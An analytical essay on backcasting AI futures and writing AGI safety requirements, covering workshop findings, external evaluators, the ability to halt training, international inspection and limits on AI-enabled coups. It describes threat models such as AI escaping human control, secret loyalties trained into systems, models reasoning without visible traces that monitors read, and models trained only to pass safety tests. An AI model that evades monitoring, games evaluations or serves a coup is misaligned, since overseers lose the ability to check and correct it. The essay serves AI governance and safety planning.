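The "Rising Choir" group came closest in the afternoon, when it argued that AI "will certainly not be a technological singularity". Lempert and colleagues define a singularity as the point at which a technology escapes human control and keeps improving itself until it surpasses all human intelligence. The scenario had given regulators some of the credit for preventing AGI, but the group replaced this with a prediction that leaves regulators nothing to do. The prediction also rules out less than the scenario did, because developers could build an AGI that never improves itself out of control.

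### What the groups worked out

Both groups spent much of the morning disputing the scenarios. The "Rising Choir" group compared V.O.I.C.E. with TikTok, which already shapes public opinion but belongs to a single organisation. They doubted that a decentralised project could produce such a tool. They also asked whether V.O.I.C.E. would value expert information, which was about the closest the reported discussion came to asking what the AI was trying to do. They added that countries have different rules on data and free speech.

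The group was right to be sceptical of the growth figure. To become 20 times larger between 2024 and 2045, the world economy would have to grow by about 15% a year. At 3% a year, it wouldn't even double. The group noted that new technology has not always raised productivity and that many workers would need retraining.

The group working on "The Singularis" developed a pathway further. They imagined patients with chronic diseases asking for AI enhancements as treatment, regulators approving them, and the treatments gradually going from restoring health to giving some people abilities that nobody is born with. This led the group to ask who would decide which enhancements to allow and who could have them. One participant worried that an enhancement could make somebody a better criminal. The group also challenged the ten-hour week, because some people get satisfaction and status from their jobs.

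The morning was of some use, because disputing a scenario can reveal conditions its writers took for granted. But people who don't believe in an end state, or don't want it, have little reason to work out what it requires, a problem the planners who wanted to end road deaths didn't have.

By the end of the day, participants had raised several conditions that neither scenario had settled for them:

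- Many expected a few companies to control essential AI services, and feared that dependence on a small number of cloud providers would put whole economies at risk. Some thought governments might eventually have to regulate AI as a utility, like electricity.
- Governments lack the expertise to regulate AI. Participants said that most cutting-edge advice comes from people at the large technology companies, and that universities can't afford even to reproduce those companies' results.
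- Regulation has to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology while still protecting the public.
- Countries need to cooperate, so that rules and markets don't fragment and a few powerful organisations don't take most of the benefits.

The removal test from energy planning shows that avoiding concentrated power is a real requirement. If one company owned the computers that run V.O.I.C.E., it could adjust how the tool summarises opinion on a tax affecting it, and the society would no longer be decentralised in any useful sense. By the same test, government expertise is a requirement for any future that relies on regulators. That expertise would also have helped with the missing question about AGI, since officials can't enforce a limit on AI's abilities if they can't measure them.

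"Flexible regulation" is harder to test. It specifies no agency, law or date, so two people could both support it and want opposite things. The proceedings contain no dated pathway to either future, although the groups were asked to describe one. According to the briefing, the workshop would also compare the near-term steps on the two pathways, which would have worked like the robustness checks in SCENES. Lempert and colleagues report themes from the final discussion but no such comparison.

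So participants derived requirements for governing AI, at least in outline, but none for aligning it. Nobody is recorded as asking how developers would test the systems, who could shut them down, or what would happen if a test failed.

Three people took notes, and the proceedings condense four hours of group discussion into about three pages, so they may have left out a mention of AGI. They also seem to include ideas added after the workshop. They cite DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI may need less capital than people assumed, but the Chinese company's low-cost models became widely known only in January 2025, seven months after the workshop.

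### What history added

Lempert and colleagues added history because they thought AI might change society more than people could imagine unaided. Past cases can make speculation more realistic. They also remind people how different the present is from the past, which makes a very different future easier to take seriously.

The case study on labour included Britain's handloom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 as factories took over their work. For workers as a whole, wages took roughly 70 years from the 1770s to start catching up with productivity, although some recent research finds a shorter delay. A backcast from a 2045 in which everyone is prosperous therefore needs both rising productivity and a way to get the gains to workers within 20 years.

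A second case study concerned investment and growth. Thomas Edison began distributing electricity in 1882, but electricity took about 40 years to affect the economy significantly, partly because companies had to redesign their factories. If AI needed 40 years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, its main effect would come in 2062, too late for either scenario. The case study suggests that much of AI's delay may already have passed, since the first AI programs date from the 1950s.

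The remaining case study covered the monopolies in oil, electricity, railways and telephones that grew between about 1880 and 1920. Governments responded with regulatory commissions, public ownership and antitrust law, and an American court ruling broke up Standard Oil in 1911. The solutions varied from place to place, and the writers stress that people chose them.

After lunch, the "Rising Choir" group moved on from whether V.O.I.C.E. was plausible to how 20th-century institutions would have to change. They discussed Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage complicated shared problems without state direction. They also considered whether a political or economic shock might push people towards radical decentralisation, and recognised that this could end badly even though the scenario was hopeful. The other group turned to regulation and investment.

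Lempert and colleagues say the history appeared to play an important part in this change. It may have, but they had no comparison group, and people who have spent a morning airing their objections might move on to bigger questions after lunch even without the history. Participants had also received 30 pages of case studies before the workshop, and the "Rising Choir" group was already discussing how large technology companies monopolise AI tools before lunch.

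The choice of case studies may also have influenced which requirements participants found. They read about displaced workers, investment bubbles and monopolies, and finished the day worried about inequality, private funding of research and monopolies. None of the case studies was about people holding a technology below a certain level.

RAND had other precedents available: *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) considers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that international governance like that for nuclear technology may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that people can monitor. Genetic engineering may be a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, which is closer to the open-source world of "Rising Choir". A case study on nuclear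 inspectors might have led someone to ask who inspects the data centres in 2045, and what happens when a country refuses to let the inspectors in.

### The organisers' plans for next time

Lempert and colleagues recommend letting participants write their own scenarios, which might extend the workshop to two days. Participants should then spend less time disputing someone else's scenario, but they could still assume away a difficult condition, as several of the Existential Hope worlds show. Lempert and colleagues also recommend more detail and data in the scenarios, and a wider range of participants, including people from marginalised communities and underrepresented regions. They don't mention the condition about AGI in any of their recommendations.

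They acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate whether history helped. Future organisers could survey participants before and after, analyse what they say, and compare workshops with and without historical cases. A similar comparison could test the treatment of AGI. Organisers could give every group "Rising Choir", tell half the groups only that AI had not become AGI, and ask the other half who had prevented it and how. They could then count how many pathways in each half named somebody with the power to enforce the limit.

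## Writing AI requirements so that dropping one is visible

Asking who prevented AGI, and how, would make workshop participants think about a requirement they might otherwise miss. How they write down their answer partly determines whether anybody remembers it a year later. An entry such as "international cooperation on AI safety" can disappear from a list without anyone noticing, because it assigns nobody a task. An entry is harder to lose if participants write down why the future depends on it, who must act and by what date, which signpost would show that they are failing, and what happens then.

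This section uses a simplified version of the future in the Future of Life Institute's contest as an example. In 2045, AGI has existed for five years, and the world has had no catastrophe and no seizure of power. A catastrophe here means AI systems killing people on the scale of a major war or permanently escaping human control. A seizure of power means a small group using AI to take over a country unlawfully.

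### Working back from 2045

By 2044 many organisations are using AGI, and none of their systems has caused a catastrophe. The systems are either aligned or containable, and developers had good reason to believe this before release. But a developer that has spent billions on a system wants to believe it is safe, so somebody outside the company must have checked. A careless developer in another country could have skipped the checks, so rival governments must have agreed to prevent that.

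None of this rules out a seizure of power. An AGI that faithfully does what its operator intends would greatly help an operator who intends a coup, so something else must have limited what a small group could do with one. Some systems also probably failed their tests the first time. When that happened, developers must have been able to stop, and must have done so.

| No. | Requirement | Who must act | Latest date | Signpost of failure | What happens then |
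|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody deploys an AGI without strong evidence that it is aligned or contained | Developers, and a standards body that decides what counts as strong | 2035 | In 2033, testers still miss faults that colleagues planted in trial models | Developers keep to weaker systems while governments fund more research |
| 2 | Evaluators whom developers can't dismiss see the evidence and can refuse approval | National legislatures | 2030 | A developer withholds evidence that evaluators asked for | The regulator blocks the developer's next model |
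| 3 | Every state able to build AGI accepts the same limits, and inspectors confirm it | Heads of government, starting with the United States and China | 2035 | By 2032, no country has let foreign inspectors into a large data centre | Governments settle for advance notice of large training runs and keep their own limits |
| 4 | No small group can direct an AGI alone or in secret | Legislatures, courts and company boards | 2032 | An audit finds that one executive can rewrite a system's instructions unaided | The operator loses access until an independent body approves every change |
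| 5 | Developers and governments can halt AI training and use, for years if necessary | Developers, data centre owners and regulators | 2028 | A practice halt fails | Nobody starts a larger training run until a practice halt succeeds |

The dates are illustrative, but planners can work them out by counting backward. Suppose evaluators need two years to examine the first AGI before its release in 2040, and researchers need three years before that to try the tests on weaker systems. The standards body then has to settle on its tests by 2035.

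These dates are safe only if AGI doesn't arrive before 2040, and nobody has secured such a delay. If a company builds AGI in 2031, a treaty planned for 2035 will come too late. Each date therefore needs an alternative deadline tied to an event, such as "or before any developer trains a system that can do most of an AI researcher's job, if that is earlier".

Somebody would then have to notice the event. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. AI may pass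 an agreed trigger while experts still disagree about whether it has.

### Evidence before deployment

The end state requires only that AGI be aligned or contained, which developers could achieve by luck even if they had no evidence of it. The plan still needs that evidence, because without it nobody could tell a lucky release from a disastrous one until afterwards.

The evidence would have to be very strong. Suppose six developers each run AGI for five years, and each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. For a 95% chance of avoiding one altogether:

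(1 − p)^(6 × 5) = 0.95

This gives a p of about 0.17%, or 1 in 585. A clean record can't establish a risk that low in any reasonable time. For planners to be 95% confident that p is no higher, developers would need to have run AGI without a catastrophe for N years in total, where:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N is about 1,750, so six developers would need about 290 years. The evidence must therefore come from other sources, such as tests that catch small failures and research into how the systems work.

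Developers in late 2026 had much more evidence about current systems than about AGI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the expected harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability cannot keep the risk low once developers have built AGI, which is capable by definition.

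In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it (METR, 2026). For instance, Anthropic had counted an unanswered survey question as a negative answer.

Research into how models work has also become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were more promising, and Anthropic already used them in monitoring, but they were not reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google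 DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A complete explanation of how AI models work was one way to get the evidence. It now looks less likely to be ready in time, but the evidence is still required. This is a good reason to write the entry as "strong evidence", because a team that had written "researchers fully understand AI models" might now delete the line as unrealistic without replacing it.

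People can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this second pathway may be narrowing too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI has worked on the form the evidence should take. Aviation and nuclear companies use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required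 a review before a model moved from research to staff use and before its public release. Developers can therefore routinely require evidence before going ahead. How good the argument has to be and who outside the company could reject it are still open questions.

### Checks from outside

If every developer judged its own evidence, the most optimistic one would decide how much risk everyone faced. Outside checks are therefore necessary unless all the developers are careful.

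In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At first it set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

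The requirement therefore has owners and deadlines, but it is not law. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The government seems to prefer this arrangement. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The deadline is still a usable signpost, because in January anyone can ask which of the six companies has an auditor. But a company could pass that test by hiring an auditor and showing it very little.

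Anthropic has gone further than the accord's deadlines require. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In the October review, METR had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, unlike readers of the "Rising Choir" summary.

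In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The complaint about authority seems the strongest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors home if it dislikes their findings. The table entry therefore specifies evaluators "whom developers can't dismiss" and assigns the job to legislatures. By that standard, the requirement was unmet at the end of 2026.

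### The ability to stop

Most of the responses in the table's last column involve somebody stopping or waiting. If nobody can stop, the other four requirements lose much of their protection, because signposts would only let people see that they were in trouble.

Developers showed in 2026 that they can briefly pause training. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, a level the company had defined in advance. OpenAI slowed some of its training and strengthened its safeguards, which is roughly how a signpost should work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and by November it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

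That pause lasted 11 days. Solving a hard alignment problem might take years, and a company that stopped for that long would expect its rivals to overtake it. Anthropic once had a commitment that covered such a case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who says the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin could point to the missing promise because Anthropic had published the earlier version.

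OpenAI has since proposed that all developers accept the same limits. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its systems crossed a series of thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal doesn't settle where the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass the check.

### Agreement between rival states

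All six companies in the White House accord are American, so the accord does not restrain developers in China, and a US law wouldn't either. A government that expects its rival to race ahead has a strong reason to relax its own rules, so the lack of an international agreement also threatens the requirements at home.

In principle, there are two substitutes for agreement. One state might have a lead so large that nobody could catch up, or every country might have defences good enough to survive somebody else's misaligned AGI. The entry would then read "agreement, or a decisive lead, or adequate defences". But a state with a decisive lead in AGI could use it to take over other countries, which would endanger the other half of the end state. Adequate defences would be a real alternative, but nobody knows how to build them.

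The agreement has to include inspection, because neither government would trust the other's word. Training a frontier model currently takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. The agreement also has to specify what each country must do, which the Paris Agreement failed to do for carbon removal.

### Limits on who can command AGI

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AGI could make a coup easier. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that replaced them might be loyal only to a head of state or a company's chief executive. Someone could also train a secret loyalty into systems that other people later bought, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group.

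An army equipped with such systems could carry out a coup even if every system were perfectly aligned with the person giving the orders, so alignment alone can't achieve the end state. Legislatures also have to decide who may give which orders, companies have to stop anyone from single-handedly changing a system's instructions, and auditors have to look for hidden loyalties. The deadline should be 2032 or the day an army first uses AGI, whichever comes first.

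The accord does little to prevent a seizure of power. Board reviews might restrain a chief executive, but the announced deadlines concern companies' safety work, and none limits what a government could order an AGI to do. The list of requirements relies on governments to enforce most of its items, even though a government is one of the likelier groups to seize power. Courts and legislatures would need their own access to the audits so that no president or prime minister could suppress the findings.

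### Keeping a record of what changed

A requirement can still disappear when someone issues a new version of the list. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* offers a partial remedy. When the company completes or significantly changes one of its safety goals, it moves the old text to an archive, along with the target date and the outcome. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early, and on 19 October moved it from the current list to the archive, where anyone can compare the result with the original wording.

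The archive is limited because Anthropic chooses its own goals and judges whether it has met them. A group of planners could use the same format and add two rules. Each requirement would keep its number permanently, so a reader who saw a list numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 would know to ask about number 3. Anyone who removed a requirement would also have to record how the end state could be reached without it.

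### Two plans built around conditions

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is close to this kind of list, though it is organised in phases and is not a formal backcast. In the safety phase, governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the stability phase, they create international institutions that can withstand rivalry between states. People wait until the flourishing phase to develop transformative AI under human control. The plan derives its policies from conditions, as the Tyndall participants did. For instance, to keep superintelligence from appearing by accident, it requires that no AI system improve other AI systems or be able to break out of its environment. Governments then enforce the conditions with prohibitions, licences and limits on computing power.

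Limits on computing power weaken with time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in about 11 years:

100,000 ÷ 2^(11.3 × 12 ÷ 8) ≈ 1

Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but well before the 20 years were up they would be policing ordinary computers. The plan may need something that lasts longer, such as restrictions on research, which many people would find much harder to accept. The plan would also be very difficult politically, because the main rivals would have to join early and stay in for decades.

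The condition about AI improving AI already seems at risk. Calvin's list includes the claim that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and Amodei called this and several other items ordinary business. Whether this breaks the condition depends on how closely people direct the work. But because Miotti and colleagues wrote the condition down two years earlier, readers can see that the industry is moving away from it.

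The philosopher William MacAskill's "viatopia" is an end state more than a plan, namely a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that such a society would have very little existential risk, many different moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can still see the value of a good education. Past designers of utopias were often badly wrong about what was good, while people who only fix the most urgent problem each year may miss a decision with permanent effects, such as who controls the first AGI.

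Viatopia has the same advantage as the Natural Step's principles, because people can agree on it without agreeing on a picture of 2100. It also has the same weakness, since two governments could both promise "careful ways of making major decisions" while one of them jailed its critics. "Very little existential risk" is a stipulated requirement, like "clean power", until someone works out how to achieve it. The five entries in the table could be a start, since a catastrophe or a seizure of power would prevent most good futures.

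### Requirements that nobody knows yet

Nobody knows what aligning an AGI will take. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may have only taught the models to do well on the tests.

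A neat table could therefore give false assurance. Suppose planners put the chance of meeting all five requirements at 60%. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the list omits something indispensable, in which case people have a 20% chance of meeting it by accident. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance of reaching the end state is:

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.36

Readers who see five entries and a figure of 60% will be far too confident, because the actual chance is 36%. But the chance would be the same without the list, and people would know even less about what to work on. Planners can reduce the overconfidence by publishing the 36% figure and adding an entry for requirements no one has identified yet. That entry might require outside researchers to search for missing requirements every year, and developers to publish enough information for the search.

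Cotra's argument supports that approach. Since companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, Cotra thinks third parties should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views. Auditors who start in January 2027 will have no agreed standard to audit against, so their most useful early product might be a list of what they couldn't determine.

### Disagreement about what is necessary

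Some people would add requirements that conflict with those in the table. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. On that view, a plan needs at least one careful developer to keep up with the leading developers, and a long halt by careful developers alone would do harm. Others think the United States must stay ahead of China, or that delay itself does too much harm. Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might save many of them, people alive today could have reason to accept considerable risk to get it sooner.

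Bostrom's argument is about which future to want as well as how to reach it. The end state in the example doesn't mention how many people die of disease before 2045. If planners add "and nobody died waiting for a cure that AGI could have found", speed becomes a requirement. They should make that change in the end state, where everyone can see it, and then address the conflict between speed and the ability to halt.

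Amodei's argument is about means, so evidence can count for or against it. Planners could write "a careful developer stays at the frontier" as a requirement of one pathway and give it a signpost, such as whether rivals adopt that developer's safeguards within two years. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and by December all six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors, although the White House may deserve more credit for this than Anthropic. That year, critics also accused Anthropic of weakening its own commitment to stop.

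### Writing the condition into the sentence

However carefully planners write the list, most people will only hear a sentence about it. Here are four ways to write that sentence:

- "By 2045, AGI has cured most diseases."
- "By 2045, safe AGI has cured most diseases."
- "By 2045, AGI has cured most diseases, provided that governments inspect one another's data centres."
- "By 2045, governments that inspect one another's data centres have used AGI to cure most diseases."

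The opening version has no condition. Adding "safe" helps little, because readers take it as a description of the technology and don't ask who made it safe. "Tool AI" has the same problem. In the version with "provided that", an editor short of space can cut everything after the comma. The condition is harder to cut from the version that begins with governments, because the people who meet it are the subject of the sentence.

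The Danish headline could have been written the same way: "By using a third less energy than forecast, Zealand can live on its own renewables in 2050." An editor could still remove the savings, but only by deliberately changing the sentence, and anyone who compared the two versions would see the change.

A sentence has room for one or perhaps two conditions, so planners have to choose which to include. The least likely requirement is a sensible choice, because the plan can't be more likely to succeed than that requirement is to be met. In the worked example, it is probably the agreement between rival states. Companies have at least begun to hire auditors and practise stopping, but the six that signed the accord all come from one country.
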